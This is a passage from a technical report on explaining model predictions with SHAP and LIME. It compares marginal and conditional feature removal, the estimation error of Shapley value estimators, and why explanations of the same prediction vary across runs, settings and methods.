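| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
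| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the mask keeps x₂ and removes x₁. Marginal removal fills in x₁ with values from the whole table, which average 0. Conditional removal uses only rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of those rows.

Two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Under marginal removal, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ adds 0 in both orders, so the scores are (1, 0). Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

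The second result is consistent with the null player axiom, even though x₂ gets half of the credit and the model never uses it. The axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under conditional removal, keeping x₂ raises v from 0 to 1, so x₂ is not a null player in v. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains this with a similar example.

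### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues treat the choice as a causal question. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs as they would otherwise be. Observing that the input has this value is different, because the observation also carries information about the other inputs. In the two-column table, an observer who sees that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1, but setting x₂ to 1 inside the program changes neither x₁ nor the output. Marginal removal corresponds to setting the value, and conditional removal to observing it.

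The argument does not depend on how the features influence each other in the world. Age may well affect blood pressure in patients, but someone can still type any combination of the two into the program. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider marginal removal right in principle, not just a convenient approximation.

They also compared the rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of people's movements, and marginal removal gave smaller errors. This evidence is weaker than the causal argument because the test was circular. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is exactly what marginal removal gives for a linear model.

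Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to conditional removal. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten columns. Conditional removal still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In an audit for discrimination, such a score could make people think the model uses a column that has no effect on its predictions.

Conditional scores also depend heavily on the method used to estimate the conditional distribution. If no other patient in the data has any of the same exact values as the patient whose prediction is being explained, keeping a single column narrows the data down to that patient. The first column in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every column the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of random noise in the data was enough to cause this. Counting patients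 with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Sundararajan and Najmi themselves prefer a fixed baseline. They prove that only its scores satisfy a longer list of axioms, which apply to the model itself instead of to v. The analyst still has to choose the baseline, but they see this as an advantage. If someone has been refused a loan, for example, the baseline can use the applicant's age, so that age gets no score and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

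### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal combines values that may never occur together. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third value independently produces a row that breaks this rule, unlike any the model was trained on. The model's output for that row may be arbitrary, but it is still used to compute the scores. A fixed baseline has the same weakness, since a sentiment model does not normally receive reviews like "Her acting … … to …".

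In the two-column table, a model that computes 6x₁ − 5x₂ gives the same output as f on every real row, because the columns are always equal. Its marginal scores are 6 and −5, while f's are 1 and 0, but both models have conditional scores of 0.5 and 0.5. A supporter of marginal removal can argue that the two models do respond differently when someone changes one input alone. A supporter of conditional removal can reply that this never happens, because the inputs always change together.

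Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often marginal removal leads to wrong explanations. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points all features followed a common pattern, and in the other 1 percent the first five features departed from it. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal led to far fewer wrong explanations. Marginal removal failed because it mixed values from different points, which broke the common pattern and created new outliers.

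Frye and colleagues also warn that a model can be built to look harmless to explainers that query it with unrealistic inputs.

Supporters of conditional removal can even defend giving a score to a column the model does not use. A lender might delete a protected attribute from its data while the model still relies on other columns that reveal it. Conditional removal can give the deleted attribute a score, which draws attention to this indirect influence. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrate the effect with a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They also included body mass index in the explanation, although it was not an input to the model. Its score was zero under marginal removal. Under conditional removal it was non-zero, because body mass index correlates with columns that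 the model uses.

The drawback of this ability is that the scores depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. Adding body mass index made the other features look less important, although the model had not changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact duplicate of a column can also change the scores of all the others. They call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" because each causes serious problems.

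### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. Marginal removal is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional removal is "true to the data" because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

They illustrate the first purpose with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected, because changing a column that the model does not use cannot change its prediction. An applicant who wants a different decision therefore needs to know which columns the model uses.

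The second purpose is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave nonzero scores to genes that the model did not use. Marginal scores also recovered more of the 40 genes when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over similar genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

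The purpose of this report is to find out what a model does with its input, which favours marginal removal or a fixed baseline. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for most applications that aim to explain the model itself. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Their method sets features as marginal removal does but evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble real data. They report that it gives more accurate explanations than either standard approach.

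The amount of computation required has also influenced the choice between conditional and marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, but they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which turns it into marginal removal. Conditional removal requires a separate distribution for every set of kept features. Some researchers now train a single generative model to supply all of these distributions, as Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) do in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*.

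Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), marginal removal now dominates, and SHAP's creators have adopted it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for decision trees, use it by default. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as the standard. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name "SHAP value" which rule produced a score. A non-zero exact marginal score proves that the model uses the feature, whereas a non-zero conditional score may mean only that the feature correlates with one that the model uses.

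## How Shapley values are estimated, and how large the error is

An exact Shapley value generally requires the model's output for every mask. The three-word review has only eight masks, but an input with 60 features has more than 10¹⁸, and a model that runs a thousand times per second would need over 36 million years to process them. In practice, SHAP values are therefore usually estimates, except for models whose structure allows exact values to be computed faster.

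### When exact computation is hard

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) examines which models allow such a shortcut. It proves that, for independent features, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's average output. By efficiency, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so anyone who has the scores can find the average by subtraction. Computing the scores therefore cannot be easier than computing the average. The rest of the proof, which is longer, shows how to recover the scores from the model's average outputs under a series of altered feature probabilities.

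The average output is easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees and random forests, and so are their SHAP scores. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, computing either is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. For logistic regression, this result applies when the output is a probability. If the analyst explains the log-odds instead, the model is linear and its SHAP scores are easy to compute.

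When features are dependent, computing Shapley values with conditional removal can be hard even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues give the example of a model that returns one of its inputs. If the other features all depend on that input, deciding whether a score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. These results concern exact scores, but sampling can still give good approximations.

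### Averaging over random orders

The simplest way to estimate a Shapley value is to draw some orders at random and average the feature's contributions over them. In the six orders of the review, "never" contributes −1, −1, 3, 4, −3 and 4, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.77. The average over n random orders has a standard error of 2.77/√n, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 770 orders, and halving it takes four times as many. Features whose contributions vary less with context need fewer orders. "Impress" has a standard deviation of only 0.76 and needs about 58 orders for a standard error of 0.1.

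Sampling 770 orders is unnecessary when only six exist, but the formula does not depend on the number of features, so 770 orders would also be enough for 60 features with the same spread of contributions. Each order would require running the model on 59 partial masks, for a total of about 45,000 runs.

Drawing each order together with its reverse reduces the error. For "never", the three possible pairs average 1.5, 1.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 50 pairs, or 100 orders instead of 770. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that a single pair gives the exact scores if no more than two features interact at a time. Features interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The three pairs for "never" have different averages because all three words of the review interact. If the model scored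 the complete review 0 instead of 3, this three-way interaction would disappear and every pair would average 0, which would then be the exact score.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates all the scores at once with a regression like LIME's. It fits the additive formula by weighted least squares, but replaces LIME's weights with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)]

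Here |z| is the number of features the mask keeps, and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks that keep that many. The denominator is zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so their weights are infinite. In practice, this means that the regression must satisfy two constraints:

- φ₀ equals v of the empty set.
- φ₀ plus all the scores equals v of the full set.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all masks with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. For three features, the weight is 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 for a mask that keeps one word and 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3 for a mask that keeps two. The six partial masks therefore count equally, as they did in the LIME example, and the result differs from LIME's only because of the constraints.

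The regression for the review can be solved by hand. Since φ₀ is 0 and the scores must add up to 3, the formula's prediction for any two words is 3 minus the score of the missing word. Each score therefore appears in two squared errors, one for the mask that keeps only that word and one for the mask that removes only that word. "Never" alone has the value −1, so a score of −1 would make the first error zero. "Fails" and "impress" without "never" also have the value −1, so a score of 3 − (−1) = 4 would make the second error zero. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between −1 and 4, at 1.5. In the same way, "fails" gets 1, halfway between −2 and 4, and "impress" gets 2, which makes both of its errors zero. These scores add up to 4.5, which is 1.5 too much, so least squares subtracts 0.5 from each. The results are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the same Shapley values as before.

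The weights become very unequal as the number of features grows. For 20 features, a mask that keeps one feature has nearly 49,000 times the weight of a mask that keeps ten. The kernel is also symmetric, so a mask that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a mask that removes one. LIME, by contrast, gives high weight only to masks close to the full input.

When there are too many masks to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. The second constraint holds for any sample, so the estimated scores always add up to the right total, whether or not the individual scores are accurate.

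### How fast the error falls

KernelSHAP originally came without error estimates or advice on how many masks to use. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) addressed this with a variant that is easier to analyse. The variant exactly calculates the part of the regression that depends only on how often features appear together in the masks, instead of estimating it from the sample. Its estimates are unbiased (correct on average), and their variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of sampled masks.

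The original version nevertheless works better in practice. On an income dataset, Covert and Lee found that its bias was negligible and that the unbiased variant needed about 30 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. They conjectured that the variance of the original also falls as 1/n, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved this four years later.

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which each sampled mask is paired with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes. Across four datasets, this reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, about nine on average.

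Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the calculation for the review, for example, the values of "never" alone and of "fails" with "impress" affected the scores only through their difference, so raising both by 10 points would leave every score the same. With paired masks, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part cannot add noise to the scores. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that pairing does not always help, since it also halves the number of masks drawn independently.

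The software can use the 1/n law to estimate its error as it runs. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a set fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the review, the scores run from 0.5 to 1.5, so every standard error would have to be below 0.01. The software can also use the law to forecast how many more samples it needs and to calculate a confidence interval for each score. Without these intervals, a reader cannot tell whether two similar scores differ by more than sampling noise.

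Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired orders with paired masks on an artificial function of ten features. A pair of orders gave a smaller error than a pair of masks but took about ten times as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP, which samples masks, had the smaller error. However, if the model is a sum of parts that share no features, sampling even a single order gives each part its correct total, which KernelSHAP does not guarantee.

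### Estimators with guarantees

The 1/n law describes large samples and does not bound the error for a given number of masks, such as 500. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, introduced Leverage SHAP, a modified KernelSHAP with such a bound. It first picks how many features to keep, with every number from 1 to M − 1 equally likely, and then picks a random mask of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large masks more often.

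Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to M log M is enough to ensure, with high probability, that

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

Here φ̃ is the list of estimated scores, φ is the list of exact scores, and ‖φ‖² is the sum of their squares. A smaller ε requires more evaluations. γ measures how badly the additive formula fits the masks, relative to how much the scores differ from one another. It is zero for a perfectly additive model and 32 for the review. In their experiments too, the estimates became less accurate as γ increased, so features that act jointly make the scores harder to estimate as well as to interpret.

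On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On the largest of the eight datasets, with ten evaluations per feature, the median error as a share of the overall size of the scores was about 30 percent for basic KernelSHAP, 13 percent for the optimised version and 10 percent for Leverage SHAP. Ten evaluations per feature are therefore too few to compare scores in detail.

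According to Musco and Witter, later work by Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) also established guarantees for KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that a number of samples proportional to M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP, and to M log² M for Leverage SHAP, is enough for the 1/n law to describe nearly all of the error. The results don't specify the constants of proportionality, so an analyst still has to estimate the error from the samples.

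Other recent methods fit a more flexible surrogate than the additive formula. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a method that can fit decision trees to the sampled values, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then use sampling only to correct for the part of v that the trees missed. By the additivity axiom, the two sets of scores add up to the Shapley values of v. With enough samples, the error can be several orders of magnitude smaller than that of Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that skipping this correction is risky, because the scores of a surrogate that cannot represent v may stay wrong however many masks it learns from.

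Their own method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the most important interactions and then fits a regression to the odd part of v. They compared it with ten other estimators, using about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors of five methods for a language model that classifies film reviews and for a model trained on crime data. The two models' outputs are on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

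| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens | Crime data, 101 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00062 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.75 |
| Trees without correction | 0.00036 | 5.3 |
| Trees with correction | 0.000031 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.13 |

Another method in the comparison assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on a tree model trained on cancer data, but its error on the film reviews was about 35 times as large as OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such interactions are negligible in most tree models but remain strong in deep neural networks. A method that is accurate on tabular data may therefore be inaccurate on text.

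Some methods are designed mainly to save time. In *SIM-Shapley*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) update the scores after each small batch of masks and average the new result with the previous ones. They report up to 85 percent less computing time. To explain a single prediction by a credit model, KernelSHAP took 3.11 seconds on average and SIM-Shapley took 0.52. Across four datasets, the correlation between the two methods' scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

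These correlations are weaker evidence than the errors in the table. They measure agreement with KernelSHAP's estimates instead of the exact values, and they can be high even if every score is twice as large as it should be. Fan and colleagues also explained a prediction of whether a patient would die in hospital, and the top ten features from the more stable version of their method included only six of KernelSHAP's top ten.

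### Methods that use the model's structure

The estimators described so far work with any model. When the analyst can see inside the model, faster methods can be used, but each depends on particular assumptions.

**Linear SHAP** needs no sampling, because the marginal scores of a linear model follow from its coefficients and the features' means, as in the previous section. For φ₀ and the scores to add up to the model's output, φ₀ has to be the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee instead give φ₀ as the model's intercept, which equals the average output if, for example, every feature has a mean of zero.

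**TreeSHAP** applies to decision trees and to models that add up the outputs of many trees. A tree sends each input down one path to one leaf, so its average output is a sum over leaves, and each leaf involves only the features tested on its path. With marginal removal, TreeSHAP can therefore compute exact scores quickly. The original version instead used the tree's structure to approximate conditional removal. Van den Broeck and colleagues show by example that this algorithm does not always return the values it was meant to compute. They also prove that computing those values exactly is #P-hard, so a simple fix is unlikely. TreeSHAP's results usually differ from KernelSHAP's because the two use different value functions, as Mayer and Wüthrich note, so more sampling would not remove the difference.

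**Deep SHAP** applies to neural networks. It computes Shapley values for the network's simple components, such as a weighted sum or a single activation function, and combines them by working backwards from the output, much as the chain rule combines derivatives. This is fast, but Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes that the features are independent and that the network is approximately linear.

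A single unit can show the resulting error. Suppose it outputs 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, both inputs are 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. The output is 1 with both inputs present and 0 for every other mask, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Deep SHAP divides the output in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum, and returns ⅔ and ⅓. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so checking the total again does not reveal the error.

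**Trained explainers** spread the computation over many predictions. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a second neural network to output all the scores for an input in one pass. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted squared error over many inputs and masks, and new inputs can then be explained without further masks. The method relies on new inputs resembling the training inputs. The scores may be wrong for an unusual input, and the explainer doesn't output a standard error that would reveal this.

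### Error that more samples do not remove

All the standard errors and guarantees above describe how far an estimate may be from the exact Shapley values of a particular v. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP's correctness also depends on the value function it receives. For the table with two identical columns in the previous section, KernelSHAP with marginal removal gives scores of 1 and 0. If the analyst wanted the conditional scores, which are 0.5 and 0.5, each score is off by 0.5. Sampling more masks would narrow the confidence intervals around 1 and 0 but would not reduce this error.

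Besides substituting marginal for conditional removal, Lundberg and Lee suggest saving computation by replacing the average output over many baseline values with the output for the average baseline value. This approximation is valid if the model is linear. For example, a nonlinear model might return 1 if blood pressure is too high or too low, and 0 otherwise. If half of the patients have abnormal blood pressure but the average is normal, the average output is 0.5, while the output for the average blood pressure is 0. A patient with high blood pressure then gets a score of 0.5 for it if the baseline is the average output, and 1 if it is the output for the average blood pressure. Each score is exact for its own value function.

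Even with the right removal rule, v is often itself an estimate, because the software averages over a limited number of data rows. Fumagalli and colleagues used 50 rows in their tests on tables, so the "exact" scores in those tests are exact only for those 50 rows. Evaluating more masks makes the estimates more precise for the rows used, but more rows are needed to bring the scores closer to those for the whole dataset.

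## Why the same prediction can receive different explanations

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ even if both follow their method correctly. The scores may change because LIME draws new random masks, the analyst picks another setting, the input changes slightly, or someone uses a different method or retrains the model. Papers describe all of this as instability. Some of it is a fault of the explainer and some reflects the model's own behaviour, so the remedies differ.

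### Repeated runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset. The model was a random forest of 500 trees that classified tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 random samples and listed the five most important measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order varied.

The model and the case stayed the same between runs, so this variation comes from the explainer. The lasso selects features one at a time, each time picking the one that correlates best with what the earlier features leave unexplained. If two candidates are almost tied, the random samples determine which one is selected, and that choice affects the later ones. Generated text adds further randomness, because the model may write something different each time.

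The problem can be much worse with more features. Zhou and colleagues also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, or 600 features in all. Over 20 runs, two runs named the same top feature 37% of the time for one patient and 31% of the time for another.

Their remedy, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a fresh sample. If the lead is too small, S-LIME draws more samples. For example, if the test requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors and the observed lead is 0.8, S-LIME needs (1.645/0.8)², or about 4.2, times as many samples, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. With S-LIME, the first four features in the breast cancer case were the same in all 20 runs, and the average Jaccard index for the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. For both sepsis patients, the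 top three were always the same.

This stability requires more computing time. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 samples for the breast cancer case and up to 100,000 for the sepsis cases, instead of LIME's 1,000. A limit is necessary because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on text classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 masks with explanations made with the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0 and 84.0 percent on two collections of documents and 71.5 percent on IMDB film reviews. These figures combine the effects of a new random draw and a different number of masks, so they do not measure the effect of rerunning LIME with the same settings. Explanations differed more for longer documents and less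 as the number of masks grew. Burger and colleagues also point out that an earlier test with only 500 masks made LIME look much less stable than it is at normal settings.

The convergence proof by Garreau and von Luxburg implies that repeated runs of tabular LIME on a linear model would agree if they used enough samples. Fixing the random seed would also make every run identical, but it would hide the sampling error without reducing it. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) note in *OptiLIME* that fitting the surrogate to existing training cases instead of random samples gives the same result every time, but may approximate the model badly where training cases are scarce. Sampled SHAP values also vary between runs, and their standard errors show by how much.

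### The kernel width

LIME's scores also depend on the kernel width, which controls how quickly a mask's weight falls as the mask removes more features. When all eight masks of the review had equal weights, "impress" had the highest score. If the weight instead halves with each missing word, it is 1 for the full review and ½, ¼ and ⅛ for versions missing one, two and three words.

These weights are proportional to the probabilities of the masks if each word stays in with probability 2/3, independently of the others. A word's coefficient is therefore still the average output with the word minus the average output without it, but the averages now favour fuller reviews. For "never", the context with both other words counts 4/9, each context with one of them counts 2/9, and the context with neither counts 1/9:

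- with "never": (4·3 + 2·1 − 2·1 − 1·1)/9 = 11/9
- without "never": (−4·1 − 2·2 + 2·2 + 1·0)/9 = −4/9

The difference is 15/9, or 1.67. The same calculation gives 1.33 for both "fails" and "impress", so "never" is now the top word. The table adds two cases that also use every mask once and no penalty.

| Weight with 0, 1, 2 and 3 words missing | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (equal weights) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
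| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0.0003 (default text kernel) | 2.17 | 1.93 | 1.37 |
| limit of an ever narrower kernel | 4 | 4 | 2 |

"Impress" falls from first place to last. Each row is the exact least-squares fit for its weights, so the differences between rows are not sampling error. The top row gives a word's average effect over all contexts, while the bottom row gives the drop in the output when that word alone is missing from the full review. Both describe the model correctly but measure different things, so a list of LIME scores is hard to interpret without the kernel width. If the model were additive, all four rows would be the same, so scores that change with the width, apart from sampling noise, are a sign that the surrogate's form does not match the model.

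In tabular LIME, the choice of kernel width can give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53 for their model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the score for x₂ became zero but the score for x₁ did not.

The cause is that LIME divides each column into bins. For a linear model, the coefficient LIME gives a column depends on the difference between the column's weighted average inside the explained value's bin and its weighted average outside it. The weighted average over all samples is close to the explained value when the kernel is narrow, and moves towards the mean of the data as the kernel widens. If it passes the middle of the bin, there is a width at which the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero. The formula also implies that the coefficient has opposite signs just below and just above this width,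 so a small change in width could turn evidence for a prediction into evidence against it. This is a fault of the explainer, because the model's dependence on the column stays the same. At the width where the coefficient should be zero, drawing more samples would only bring it closer to zero.

### Very narrow kernels

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) examines why image explanations become unstable when the kernel is narrow. In the kernel it analyses, at the default width of 0.25, a single missing patch reduces a mask's weight to e⁻¹⁶, about 10⁻⁷. In an image with 20 patches, a typical mask removes ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two random masks in 100,000 remove fewer than two patches.

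With such weights, the squared errors sum to almost zero, so the ridge penalty dominates the regression and pulls every score towards zero. The ranking then depends on tiny differences between scores, which vary with the random sample. The severity of this problem depends on the distance measure. The cosine distance that LIME uses for text would give much less extreme weights, because removing one of 20 features produces a distance of only 0.025.

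Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds each. At the default width, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. The surrogate's R² was close to zero, so the scores were uninformative as well as unstable.

GLIME, the method of Tan and colleagues, builds LIME's weights into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and then gives every mask the same weight. If the weight halves with each missing feature, as in the calculation for the review, this probability is 2/3. Both methods approach the same scores as the number of masks grows, but GLIME needs fewer masks to get close to them. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 masks, so GLIME saves computing time.

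Scores can agree perfectly between runs without containing any information about individual patches. This could happen at a width of 0.25, where the formula removes a given patch only about once in nine million draws. Applied literally, it would almost always fill a sample of 400 masks with copies of the complete image. Anyone using a stabilised method should therefore also check how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on masks that remove patches.

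Visani and colleagues describe kernel width as a trade-off between stability and fit. A wide kernel steadies the coefficients by using more varied samples, but a linear formula usually fits a large neighbourhood less well. With OptiLIME, the analyst chooses a required R², such as 0.9, and the software searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 medical features. They examined explanations for two people, one of which required a narrower kernel and had less stable scores, probably because the model was less linear around that person. They also advise against the ridge penalty, which is meant for noisy data, because a model's outputs contain no noise.

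### Similar inputs

If a small change to an input leaves the prediction almost the same, a user may expect the explanation to stay almost the same too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how far a method departs from this expectation:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for x, and the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x, 0.1 in their experiments. The ratio divides the change in the scores by the change in the input. A high value means at least one nearby input has a very different explanation. No value marks a method as acceptable, so the measure is only useful for comparisons. When inputs are categories and cannot change by small amounts, the maximum runs only over real cases from the test data.

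On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a small neural network, their scores sometimes differed considerably between neighbouring points. When noise was added to pictures of handwritten digits, the explanations changed even though the classifier's probability for the predicted digit barely did. LIME's explanations changed dramatically in some cases.

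For LIME, this measure mixes sensitivity to the input with sampling noise. Even two runs on the same input give different scores, and dividing that difference by a very small distance produces a large ratio.

Some sensitivity also comes from the model itself. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. The branches may use completely different features, so a correct explanation has to change between the two inputs. If the scores change by a distance of 1, the ratio of that change to the change in the input is 1/0.02 = 50, even though both explanations are correct.

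*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that explanations tend to be more stable near an input when the model changes smoothly there. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the scores from C-LIME, a variant of LIME, change by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between two inputs, where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the size of the random perturbations. Doubling σ halves this bound, but the explanation then covers a larger neighbourhood, as it does with a wider kernel.

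Burger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for harmless-looking word changes that alter LIME's explanation but not the predicted label. In one patient's description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

When two texts receive the same label but different explanations, the difference does not necessarily come from the explainer, because the model may respond differently to the two texts once words are missing. An analyst can check this by applying the same masks to both texts. If the model's outputs nearly match but the feature scores differ, the difference comes from the explainer.

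How steady an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a model that relies partly on background noise in an image. Someone debugging the model needs to see that noise in the explanation. Someone using the model to learn about the objects in the images needs to see the features it relies on consistently, and may want the explanation to be even steadier than the model. Their paper *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) builds steadiness into the model itself, using networks that produce their own explanations. These explanations were consistently more robust than those from the other methods tested. Because the approach requires building a new model, it cannot explain one already in use.

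### Different methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most counted two explanations as disagreeing if their top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. However, 24 ignored differences in the size of the scores, because the methods define their scores differently.

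Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. SHAP ranks the words of the review as "impress", "never", "fails", while LIME with the default text weights in the table ranks them as "never", "fails", "impress". Feature agreement is 0 for k = 1 and one half for k = 2, because only "never" is in both top twos. For k = 3 it is 1, since there are only three words, but rank agreement is still 0.

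Both rankings come from exact calculations on the same eight outputs, and they differ only because the methods weight a word's contexts differently. SHAP is the method to use for scores that add up to the output, while deleting a word and running the model shows what happens without it.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

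### Equally good models

Explanations can also differ because training could have produced another model that is just as accurate. In the table with two identical columns, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ make the same prediction on every real row, but their exact marginal SHAP scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. Researchers call the existence of many good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

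Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a theorem from this effect. It concerns rankings by global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and uses three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
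- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, so it contains no ties.

"Complete" has a different meaning here from the efficiency property, which other papers also call completeness.

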